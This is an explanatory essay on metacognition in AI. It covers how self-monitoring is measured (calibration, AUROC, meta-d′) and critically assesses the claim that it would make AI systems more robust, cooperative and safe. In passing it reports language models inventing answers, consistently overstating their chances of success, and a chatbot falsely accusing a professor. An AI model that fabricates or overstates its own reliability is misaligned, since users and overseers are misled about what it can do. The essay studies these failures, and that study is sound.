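# The argument that metacognitive AI would be more robust, cooperative and safe

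## What metacognition is and how it is measured

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. For example, a cardiologist might notice that she does not understand a patient's symptoms and ask a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She is monitoring when she notices the gap in her understanding, and she exercises metacognitive control when she responds to it by asking for help. Her knowledge of hearts and the risk scores she calculates are object-level strategies, which are ways of solving the medical problem itself.

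Psychologists have studied metacognition in people for more than a century. AI researchers have taken it up more recently, and some now argue that poor metacognition is partly why AI systems fail in new situations, explain themselves badly, cooperate poorly and pose risks. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Imagining and building wise machines*, using the cardiologist, whom they call Daphne, as their example. Sceptics reply that a system with bad goals could use the same skills.

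### Monitoring, control and object-level strategies

The vocabulary of metacognition comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta-level receives information about the object level through monitoring, and starts, continues or stops its actions through control. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control returns no information by itself, so it needs monitoring as a separate component. Monitoring can also exist without control, and their example is a time traveller who can observe history but not interfere with it.

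In an experiment from the same research programme, college students studied a list of items at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it. They then recalled only 49% of the list. The students controlled how long they studied, but apparently monitored their learning poorly. Nelson and Narens add that the role of motivation needs more study. They conclude that researchers should treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, which are useful once its distortions are known. The same caution seems right for a machine that reports how sure it is.

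Johnson and colleagues list several kinds of object-level strategy: heuristics (rules of thumb that need little information), narratives (causal stories and analogies that people use to explain and predict), and decision technologies (formal procedures such as Daphne's risk scores). A person has many such strategies, and they conflict. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts" would have led Daphne to opposite decisions. In their account, metacognition therefore has three functions: to seek the inputs that a strategy needs, to choose between strategies that conflict, and to check whether the outcome is plausible. In their example of the last function, a mother named Willa tells her quarrelling children to compromise, but would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Each function requires both monitoring and control. For example, a person has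 to notice that a fact is missing before looking for it.

### Checking accuracy and coordinating viewpoints

Some metacognition serves accuracy on well-defined tasks. A student who rechecks a sum, or a doctor who asks herself whether she remembers a dosage correctly, is trying to get closer to an answer that is right whatever anyone thinks of it. A family quarrel about money has no such answer, because the parties hold values that nobody can put on one scale. Johnson and colleagues use the term perspectival metacognition for the skills that such problems demand, which are skills of coordinating viewpoints, one's own included. They name six:

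- Intellectual humility: awareness of what one does and does not know.
- Scenario flexibility: considering the different ways in which a situation could unfold.
- Context adaptability: identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others.
- Epistemic deference: willingness to defer to other people's expertise.
- Perspective seeking: drawing on more than one point of view.
- Viewpoint balancing: recognising and integrating interests that conflict.

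Daphne uses four of these in a row. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms (humility), asks her colleague (perspective seeking), considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability), and adopts his view (deference). For scenario flexibility, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused the loss.

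The two kinds of metacognition overlap. Daphne's humility is partly a judgement about whether her diagnosis is likely to be right, which a later test could settle. Among the perspectival skills, humility comes closest to what researchers can already measure, while viewpoint balancing is still far from measurable.

### How AI researchers use the word

Most current work on metacognition in AI concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers in this area use the word loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on a definition. Many papers use the term when a model simply reflects on its output and revises it. Others use it for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, or for its belief that it knows a claim, true or not. One of the stricter definitions requires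 observable evidence that a model changes strategy when the demands of a task change.

A reasonable test, based on Nelson and Narens's distinction, is whether a judgement about the first attempt caused the revision. If it did, the revision is metacognitive control. A program that redrafts every answer regardless of quality does no monitoring. Johnson and colleagues use the term more broadly and count chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps, as a metacognitive technique. But written steps seem to be object-level work until something evaluates them.

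Research on machines has also been lopsided. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, reports many methods for detecting errors but very little work on controlling cognitive resources, such as deciding whether a problem deserves more effort. One exception he describes is a system that turns word problems into equations and calls a more powerful language model when a warning signal suggests an error. Slightly more than half of the warnings were false alarms, but the system still reached about 88% accuracy overall. Even crude monitoring can evidently be useful if acting on a false alarm has only minor drawbacks.

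### Calibration, sensitivity and efficiency

To measure monitoring, researchers ask questions and record a confidence level for each answer. With a language model, they can ask for the confidence in words or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. They then compare confidence with correctness, looking for three things.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she gave a 60% chance of rain. Computer scientists usually report the expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect score. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin.

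But a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows this with two imaginary models. Model A is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Model B gets 80% right, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points, but discarding its answers below, say, 80% confidence would remove all the wrong ones and keep all the right ones.

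Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The common score for it is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model B scores 1, and Model A scores 0.5, which is chance. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 was overconfident on the same questions, so a model can have a fair amount of sensitivity and still be poorly calibrated.

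Comparing AUROCs between systems is risky, because the score depends on how good each system is at the task. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the extreme case of a person who guesses throughout a two-choice test. She gets about half the questions right by luck, so she cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, however self-aware she is. A system's skill at the task thus limits the sensitivity it can show, and one system may score higher than another merely because the questions were easier for it.

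Metacognitive efficiency corrects for this. The correction uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy. Suppose the task is to say whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review gives the observer some amount of internal evidence, that the amounts for positive and for negative reviews follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the observer answers "positive" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (read "d-prime"):

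d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that the observer calls positive. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 2.

Meta-d′ runs the reasoning backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need in order to produce the ratings that the real observer gave. The two quantities share a unit, so one can divide them:

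metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence that was available for the answers. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence was lost before the confidence rating. Values above 1 are possible if more evidence arrives after the answer. A system with a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 2.1 is more sensitive than one with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9, because its meta-d′ is higher. But the second system is more efficient, at 0.9 against 0.7, because its confidence ratings use a larger share of the evidence available to it.

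Such reversals occur in practice. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) on three two-way tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower efficiency. AUROC mostly followed task skill, and its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9.

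Critics have shown that the ratio is not wholly independent of task skill or general overconfidence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepted the criticisms, ran the same tests on rival measures and found none clearly better. A more serious limitation for AI is that researchers designed meta-d′ for choices between two alternatives, while most of what people ask a chatbot is open-ended. Cacioli published ratios for open-ended trivia questions and later withdrew them. On such questions, the numerator and denominator both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio stays near 1 by construction. The replacement divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. It equals 0 when confidence is uninformative and does not require a choice between two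 alternatives.

### What the measures miss

All three quantities concern monitoring. A system could rank its answers perfectly by confidence and never check one of them or ask for help. Servajean and Servajean came closer to measuring control in a second experiment. They told the models that a mistake in one direction carried a high risk, then measured how far the cut-off between the two answers moved. It moved in the cautious direction in most cases, and on every task for GPT-5. This is still indirect evidence, since a system might lean away from a dangerous answer without judging its own reliability. Servajean and Servajean study whether the confidence ratings predict correctness, not the process that produces the ratings, and they do not claim that the models truly monitor themselves.

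The measures also need questions with known answers, and marking errors can distort the result. Cacioli's automatic marking program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because the models gave them in longer sentences. An earlier version of the study had reported that ranking four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. With better marking, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

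Those trivia questions have an answer key, but most of what the perspectival skills deal with does not. A scan may show whether Daphne was right to doubt her diagnosis, but not whether she properly weighed the patient's wishes against the family's. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that work on measuring metacognition has focused on calibration because it is much more tractable, and that the tasks do not capture the everyday problems they have in mind. A good AUROC on trivia is therefore weak evidence about five of the six skills, and only partial evidence about humility.

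### The four promised properties

Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI systems more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe. A robust system works reliably and without systematic bias, including in new situations. An explainable system is one its users can understand, for instance because it can communicate its decisions and reasoning to them. A cooperative system can pursue shared goals with people or other AI systems through social understanding, communication and credible commitments. A safe system avoids harmful failures, whether they come from incompetence or from pursuing goals its users did not intend.

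## The argument from human wisdom to AI

People also have to act in unfamiliar situations, justify their decisions, work with others and avoid doing harm. Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom helps people with all of these, and that AI systems would benefit from an equivalent. By wisdom they mean a combination of object-level strategies and the metacognition that manages them. They do not number their premises, but the argument has four:

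1. People handle problems that resist calculation by using metacognition to choose among object-level strategies.
2. AI systems' failures in robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety share a cause, which is weak metacognition.
3. Better metacognition would therefore reduce all four kinds of failure.
4. The four resulting qualities would strengthen one another.

The first premise is a claim about human psychology. Johnson and colleagues move from there to AI by analogy, and say so.

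### Problems that resist calculation

Johnson and colleagues call a problem intractable if it does not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. Textbook problems are the opposite case, because each has a correct answer and comes with the information a student needs to find it. A problem can be intractable in seven ways. Willa, Daphne and the political consultant, whose name is Ron, each illustrate one of them:

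- Incommensurable: the values at stake have no common scale. Willa's children are fighting about money, and there is no exchange rate between money and a good relationship with a sibling.
- Transformative: the outcome may change what the person wants. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot simply consult her present preferences, because parenthood may alter them.
- Radically uncertain: nobody can list the possible outcomes. Ron cannot foresee everything that might decide an election.
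- Chaotic: tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, as with the weather several weeks ahead.
- Nonstationary: the underlying process changes over time. A bank's fraud filter learns the habits of criminals, who then change their habits.
- Out-of-distribution: the situation lies far outside past experience, like the symptoms that Daphne does not understand.
- Computationally explosive: a best answer exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Choosing the best opening move in chess is an example.

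These problems do not all require metacognition to the same degree. A faster computer plays better chess, but it would not help Willa. Daphne's problem seems only mildly intractable, since a colleague has the information she lacks.

### How metacognition manages strategies

When calculation fails, people fall back on heuristics and stories. A heuristic such as "prioritise family relationships" ignores most of the facts of a case, which can help avoid overfitting. A method overfits when it takes account of every detail of past cases, including coincidences, and so predicts new cases badly.

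But people still have to manage their strategies, and Johnson and colleagues link a perspectival skill to each of the three functions of metacognition. Perspective seeking helps with finding inputs, because other people know things that Ron does not. Context adaptability helps with resolving conflicts. Daphne can decide between her two rules about whom to trust by asking how far her colleague's expertise applies to this patient. Viewpoint balancing is part of monitoring outcomes. Monitoring matters because a strategy that has worked for years may fail when conditions change. Willa will notice that a compromise is unfair to one child only if she considers each child's interests.

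This account is plausible, but part of it is true by definition. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as the abilities that people use to solve intractable problems, so anyone who solves such a problem must be using wisdom. The substantive claim is that choosing well among strategies matters, beyond having good ones. Willa's case does not settle this, because the life experience she draws on may simply have given her a better rule of thumb. Better evidence would come from people who know the same strategies but get different results because some of them choose better.

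### One cause for four failures

Johnson and colleagues have softened their claim that AI's shortcomings share a cause. In the first version of their paper, from November 2024, they traced these shortcomings to "one overarching failure", a lack of wisdom. In the published version, they suggest that deficits in wisdom, and in perspectival metacognition in particular, underlie the failures. As evidence, they cite findings that language models often invent an answer when they lack the relevant knowledge, and that they misjudge their goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues grant that models have some rudimentary metacognition. For example, models can sort maths problems by the method that would solve them, and on easier problems they can tell whether a step was correct.

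Such findings show that metacognition in AI is weak, but not that this weakness causes the four failures, which could each have other causes.

| Area of failure | How weak metacognition could contribute | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system stays confident in an unfamiliar situation | The training data covered too few situations |
| Explainability | The system has no accurate account of its own reasoning | The underlying computation is too complex for users to follow |
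| Cooperation | The system misjudges what its partner knows or can do | The system has no reputation or emotions to make its promises credible |
| Safety | The system does not notice that it is about to make a mistake | The developers specified the wrong goal |

Johnson and colleagues themselves mention all the causes in the right-hand column. If weak metacognition were the main cause, models with better metacognition should do better in all four areas, and improving one model's metacognition without changing anything else should improve all four. They report no such test. The four areas also overlap. Johnson and colleagues define safety to include avoiding accidents caused by a lack of robustness, so a gain in robustness counts as a gain in safety.

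Other advocates have inferred a need for metacognition from an equally mixed set of failures. *Metacognitive AI* (2024) lists a chatbot that falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment, a robot taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and a robot in South Korea that crushed a man after mistaking him for a box. It argues that pure engineering is unlikely to solve such problems, since they persist despite heavy investment. But their persistence does not show what would fix them. The robot in South Korea made a perceptual error, and self-monitoring would have helped only if it had detected some sign that the classification was doubtful.

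Even where weak metacognition contributes to a failure, strengthening it may not be enough to prevent the failure. Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition is necessary for justifying decisions, but that doesn't make it sufficient. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, who build computational models of metacognition, point out that it affects what a system does only indirectly, by improving its thinking. So metacognition helps little when the thinking is sound but the goal is wrong, or when the system notices an error but has no better alternative.

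Noticing errors can even make matters worse. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue for metacognitive AI in *Position: Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, but they cite a mathematical result that when a program sorts items into several classes, accurate detection of its errors can lower overall performance if it cannot reassign the suspect items well. Suppose a program labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and a monitor flags ten labels, of which six are wrong. If the program changes all ten and finds the right label for only three of the six, it loses four correct answers and gains three. It ends with 89 correct, one fewer than if it had ignored the monitor, even though most of the flags were right. Premise 3 should therefore say that better monitoring helps if the system can also make good use of it.

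### Two kinds of metacognition in one argument

Most of the evidence that Johnson and colleagues cite for premise 2 concerns accuracy. A model that invents a fact, or is too sure of it, has failed at a task with a right answer. Yet they identify the weak link as perspectival metacognition, which they define by contrast with checking one's answers on such tasks. A model could hallucinate often and still weigh two people's interests sensibly, or be perfectly calibrated on trivia and still be unable to help settle a family quarrel.

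The promised benefits also depend on different skills. On the accuracy side, well-calibrated confidence and a good model of one's own abilities should prevent some accidents and some errors in new situations. Cooperation between parties with conflicting interests requires the perspectival skills, as does working out the purpose of an ambiguous instruction. Explaining a decision faithfully requires access to what produced it, which neither calibration nor viewpoint balancing provides.

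Progress on calibration might carry over to intellectual humility, where the two kinds of metacognition overlap, but there is much less reason to expect it to carry over to viewpoint balancing or knowing when to defer. The argument is easier to assess if split in two. The part about accuracy has more evidence behind it, though the expected benefits are smaller, mainly fewer mistakes and more appropriate confidence. Coordinating viewpoints could bring larger benefits, including help with conflicting values, but there is little evidence about AI's perspectival skills.

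### From people to machines

Johnson and colleagues give two reasons why AI wisdom might look quite unlike human wisdom, which is a difficulty for their own analogy. First, human metacognition serves largely to save limited mental effort, and many human biases may be side effects of doing so, whereas an AI system with abundant computing power could deliberate for much longer. Second, people leave much of their thinking to others, through the division of labour and through institutions that produce knowledge, but this arrangement is not yet dominant in AI.

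They also give reasons to expect a resemblance. Computing costs money, so AI systems have to economise too. Heuristics help anyone who lacks information, however fast they can calculate. And AI systems may come to share the advantages of human social life as people integrate them into institutions. The point about information seems the most convincing. Of the seven kinds of intractability, extra computing power most directly relieves computational explosion, but no amount of it will put money and affection on the same scale. AI systems will thus face many of the same problems as people, but it doesn't follow that they need the same skills to solve them.

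The analogy also depends on where human metacognition comes from. Johnson and colleagues assume that evolution built people's metacognitive abilities into the brain, whereas people mostly learn object-level strategies from experience. They infer that experience alone is unlikely to give AI systems metacognition. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation, agrees that current systems cannot reliably tell which metacognitive strategy suits a situation, but it treats metacognitive control as a skill that people learn and then make automatic through practice. On that view, the human case gives less reason to doubt that machines could learn it the same way.

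The analogy also leaves out concern for others and for the common good, which most psychological models of wisdom include. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom, but they suggest that it is connected to this concern. When people deal repeatedly with the same partners, or when their reputation is at stake, serving the common good may be the most effective policy even for a selfish person. But this reason would not apply to an AI system that never met the same partner twice and lost nothing from a bad reputation. Wise people may benefit those around them partly because of a concern for others that metacognition alone would not supply.

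### Whether the four qualities reinforce one another

Premise 4 consists of six links that Johnson and colleagues draw between the qualities. Robustness helps cooperation because partners have more confidence in a reliable system, and safety because the system fails less often in new environments. Explainability helps robustness by making it easier for people to intervene, and cooperation by improving communication. Cooperation helps explainability, because a system that understands its users can explain itself to them better, and it helps safety by putting shared values into practice.

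Johnson and colleagues describe the result as a virtuous cycle. However, they don't say that safety improves any of the other qualities, so the cycle can only involve explainability, robustness and cooperation. It depends on cooperation improving explainability. Without that link, better explanations would still improve robustness, which would improve cooperation and then safety, but none of these gains would lead to better explanations.

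A system that understands its users well can choose an explanation that helps them understand its decision, or one that they will merely accept. Only the first kind helps anyone to intervene. Other links could also work in reverse. People may stop checking a system that rarely fails, which would make its remaining failures more dangerous. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, cite research in which displays of confidence either helped people to rely on AI appropriately or led them to rely on it too much, depending on how the system presented them. Johnson and colleagues do not estimate how strong any of their six links is. Each is a reasonable hypothesis, but a cycle needs several of them to hold at once.

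### Good strategies instead of the "right" values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their users intend. Johnson and colleagues think it faces conceptual as well as technical problems. People disagree about what an AI system should do. Some want a chatbot only to provide accurate information, while others want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Cultures and religions weigh happiness against liberty differently. Even people who agree on promoting human well-being may disagree about whether to raise the average or the total, or to care for the whole biosphere instead. Values have also changed so much in recent history that it would be rash to assume today's are correct, and building them into machines could stall moral progress.

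Johnson and colleagues therefore propose to align AI systems with good strategies for reasoning. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the system does not carry out an action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. Metacognition has to regulate this strategy, because the system must find out what the conflicting norms are and avoid being overconfident about them. Governments and markets already channel people's conflicting interests in useful directions, and Johnson and colleagues also want AI systems to join such institutions as a new kind of agent. Values could then keep developing as people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit one another.

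The 2024 version offered this approach as an alternative to alignment with specific human values. The published version more cautiously recommends it in addition to alignment, or perhaps instead of it.

An obvious objection is that people also disagree about strategies. Johnson and colleagues give deference to elders as an example of folk wisdom, but many people would reject it as a general rule. A bias toward inaction suits those who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad will ask why a medical system should withhold a risky treatment from a patient who is likely to die without it. The inaction rule also requires deciding which norms count, and viewpoint balancing requires deciding whose interests count and how much, so both reintroduce the disagreement about values.

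In defence of the proposal, people often find it easier to agree on a procedure than on an outcome. Those who disagree about a verdict may still agree that the court should hear both sides. "Consider other perspectives" and "know the limits of your knowledge" would probably win similar support. But strategies this general settle few cases, and more specific ones attract more disagreement. Strategies also need a goal. Ron's scenario planning would work equally well for any candidate. The proposal seems to reduce the problem of choosing values for AI without removing it.

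### Narrower versions of the case

Other advocates of metacognitive AI promise less, or something different, and rely less on human wisdom. Chuprov and colleagues promise accuracy, security and efficiency, and they describe their view as pragmatic: metacognition is a way to deal with the growing computational cost of AI. They propose adding a controller that decides how to process each input, for example with a small model or a large one. The aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

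total = average of (error + α × running cost) + β × complexity of the controller

The weights α and β determine how much the two kinds of cost matter compared with errors. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large model costs 10, and that the small model can handle 80% of the questions. Compared with sending every question to the large model, a controller that costs 0.5 units per question and sorts perfectly lowers the average cost from 10 units to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 = 3.3 units with no loss of accuracy, though one that sorts badly may not be worth its cost.

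Chuprov and colleagues answer several objections. One is that computing will keep getting cheaper, and they reply that reasoning about uncertainty should improve robustness at any scale. Some researchers think it is enough to generate several answers and select the best, but this costs more and is often too slow for real-time uses. Another objection is that AI already has metacognition under other names. Chuprov and colleagues concede that there has been promising work, but complain that the methods are isolated and lack a common theory. This concession makes their case less about an ability AI lacks and more about how researchers should organise their work.

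They illustrate their case with federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model without revealing their private data. A central server combines their updates. In a simulation with retinal scans, four of the 20 participants trained on data in which every label was false. Chuprov and colleagues compared six methods for filtering out bad updates. Two of them failed to exclude all the bad participants in some rounds, and the shared model ended up with larger errors. The experiment gives some support to the claim that metacognition improves security, since it shows that the choice of filter matters. But all six methods count as metacognitive on their account, so comparing them does not show how much metacognition adds. The server also checks updates from other machines, so it monitors itself only in a rather weak sense.

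Ji and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper about wise machines, promise "bounded and effective self-governance". Self-governance is effective if it makes a system's work more reliable, useful and accountable, and bounded if it stays within limits that suit the setting, such as limits on evidence, cost and authority. They define metacognition as a system's use of information about its own states and outputs to manage what it does next. This does not require consciousness or human-like introspection, and the regulation may be spread across a model, its tools, its users and an organisation.

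Their framework requires designers to specify together what the system should monitor and regulate, which procedures will do this, and how the results will reach people who can act on them. In their example, a bank's automated system has refused a loan and may calculate that the applicant would have succeeded with a higher income. Before passing this on as advice, the system should assess whether she could realistically raise her income, whether doing so would change the decision, and whether the bank would honour the result. It might then qualify the advice or withhold it.

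The framework is useful for finding weak points, such as a good uncertainty signal that users never see, but Ji and colleagues do not test it experimentally. The framework also moves away from the analogy with people. If metacognition can be spread across an organisation, findings about individual human minds are weaker evidence of how well it will work. Somebody also has to decide what the limits should be, so questions about values remain, although they are now explicit.

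Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025) promise almost as much as Johnson and colleagues do. In *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*, they expect metacognition to improve robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethical alignment. They give the system a numerical "mood", which rises after successes and falls after failures. The mood and the consistency of past performance feed into a factor between 0 and 1, and a higher factor makes the system bolder. A self-driving car, for example, might enter a more cautious mood in bad weather.

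Walker and colleagues prove that the factor always stays between 0 and 1, but this is true of any quantity computed with the S-shaped function they use, and it does not show that the resulting behaviour is safe. A run of successes could make the system boldest just before it meets something new. They let information about the context lower the factor when the stakes are high, but the system would first have to detect that they are high. They also concede that metacognition does not fully open the "black box" of a neural network, and they leave empirical testing to future work.

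Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School who wrote *Metacognition for artificial intelligence system safety* (2022), works on AI that advises people in combat. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a project summary by Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), defines metacognition as a form of self-awareness that lets a system identify potential failures and correct them. It lists four safety strategies: designing the system to be inherently safe, building in margins of safety, making sure that it remains safe when it fails, and adding procedures such as audits and training. Metacognition has a limited place among these, under safe failure, next to human override. This version of the argument requires only that a system can sometimes recognise its own faults, and doesn't depend on a theory of wisdom or a shared cause for AI's shortcomings. If the system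 misses a fault, a person can still take over.

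## Whether metacognition helps in unfamiliar situations

Robustness is the easiest of the four promised benefits to test because many of the relevant tasks have right answers. Johnson and colleagues distinguish three senses of robustness and propose a separate mechanism for each. A reliable system gives similar outputs for similar inputs, an unbiased one does not make systematic errors, and a flexible one still works on unfamiliar inputs.

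### Three senses of robustness

Suppose a medical chatbot sends one patient to hospital and tells another, with the same symptoms, to rest. It may have used a different strategy for each patient, or a single strategy that gives erratic results. According to Johnson and colleagues, a wise system would check whether it makes sense to use different strategies in comparable cases, and would reject strategies that are too inconsistent. This seems feasible because the system can answer the same question in several wordings and compare the results without knowing the correct answer, although it will miss any mistake that it makes every time.

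The second mechanism deals with consistent mistakes. Biased outputs usually come from biased inputs, so a wise system would look for gaps in its training data, perhaps request more data, and work out how the bias arose in order to correct for it. This is more demanding. For example, a program that learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs of mostly pale skin could not tell from those photographs alone that darker skin was underrepresented. It would also need information about its future patients. A language model may have picked up enough about the world to work this out.

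Johnson and colleagues argue that a wise system would be flexible because it would become less confident in a new situation, and would then try to reduce the uncertainty or find a way to act despite it. They also attribute some of the flexibility to heuristics, because simple rules sometimes work better than optimisation in situations far from past experience. But a heuristic can work well without metacognition to monitor it. Metacognition could add a warning that a strategy has stopped working. Most of the experiments below bear on whether AI systems produce such warnings and respond to them.

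### What a monitor is worth

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 4 points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for a blank. If p is the chance of being right, the average value of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so a system should answer only if it is more than 80% confident.

Two systems take a test of 100 questions. Each has the right answer to 70 of them and is perfectly calibrated. The first is 70% confident on every question, which is below the threshold, so it leaves them all blank and scores 0. Answering everything would have scored 70 − 120 = −50. The second system is 95% confident on 60 questions and 32.5% confident on the other 40. It answers the 60, gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and scores 57 − 12 = 45. Both systems have the same number of right answers, so the second's 45 points come purely from metacognitive sensitivity,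 the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Now suppose the environment changes. Accuracy on the 60 questions falls to 75%, but the second system remains 95% confident in its answers. It answers all 60, gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and scores 45 − 60 = −15. It now does worse than the first system, which still leaves everything blank. Its more informative confidence led it to answer more questions, which helped only while that confidence was accurate. If its confidence had fallen to 75% too, it would have left the 60 blank and scored 0.

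### The shared-blind-spot objection

The main objection is that a system learns how far to trust its answers from the same experience that it learns the answers from, so its confidence may be unreliable in the same situations as its answers. For instance, a bank's fraud filter learns both its verdicts and its confidence in them from past transactions. When criminals imitate honest customers' payments, the filter may approve the fraud with high confidence because it looks like the payments the filter learned to approve.

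*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a medical language model that hedged only slightly more often after its reasoning became less reliable. The change followed distillation, a form of training in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The model's final answers became more accurate and better calibrated, but more of its written reasoning steps contained factual errors. Its rate of hedging rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. Hedged steps were still about 23 percentage points more likely to contain an error than unhedged ones, almost the same gap as before. A reader could therefore still use the hedges to find the weaker steps, but could not tell from them that the reasoning as a whole had become less reliable. The second system in the example has the same problem after the change, since the answers it trusts are still better than the ones it doesn't, but not good enough.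 The parallel is imperfect because new training, not a new environment, caused the shift in the medical model.

The survey by Liu and colleagues offers more direct evidence. It reports that models have particular trouble predicting how difficult a task will be when the task is hard or far from their training data, which is when a warning would help most.

Research on people gives the objection less support. Steyvers and Peters describe evidence that some metacognitive processes serve perception, memory and reasoning, while others are specific to one of them. A general process could, in principle, keep working in a field where the person has little skill. It is an open question whether language models have anything as general.

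### Detecting that a situation is new

Defenders of metacognition can reply that a monitor only has to detect that the situation is new, which may be much easier than judging whether an answer is right. A birdwatcher, for example, can tell that a bird is new to her without knowing what it is.

In the example, suppose accuracy on the 60 questions fell because 20 of them are of a new kind. The second system gets only 7 of these right, but still gets 38 of the other 40 right, which makes 45 in total. If a detector picked out exactly the 20 new questions, the system could leave them blank and score 38 − 8 = 30 instead of −15. Even a crude detector would help. Answering a new question scores 5 × 0.35 − 4 = −2.25 points on average, while answering a familiar one scores 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75. The detector therefore improves the score as long as it raises fewer than three false alarms for each new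 question it catches.

Some changes in the world don't affect how a question is worded. "Who is the prime minister?" reads the same after a new prime minister takes office, so a novelty detector that examined only the wording would miss the change. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions they should decline to answer, including some whose correct answers had changed since the models' training data ended. On these questions, models that were more accurate elsewhere in the set tended to abstain less. A system could do better by reasoning that its information stops at a certain date and that prime ministers change. This requires an accurate model of its own limits, which is a more sophisticated ability than noticing an unusual input.

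Novelty is also a poor predictor of error. A competent system gets many new questions right, and declining them all would make it cautious but not flexible. To be flexible in Johnson and colleagues' sense, it has to do good work in the new situation, or at least find someone who can. The reply therefore works against the objection for changes that are easy to see and settings where holding back is acceptable. Elsewhere, the system still has to judge how likely it is to succeed.

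### Predicting one's own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this judgement directly in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In the first of three experiments, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than others. The Claude family was an exception, as its more capable models tended to be less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart.

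The second experiment resembles the test with penalties. Each model received nine offers of work in a row. It earned a dollar if it succeeded, lost a dollar if it failed and got nothing if it declined. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per offer. The models could see their earlier successes and failures.

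Some of them learned from this record. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling the tasks apart, but it already had some idea of which ones it could do, so being choosier was enough. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, despite having failed half the tasks. Their decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, so the weakness was in their monitoring rather than their control.

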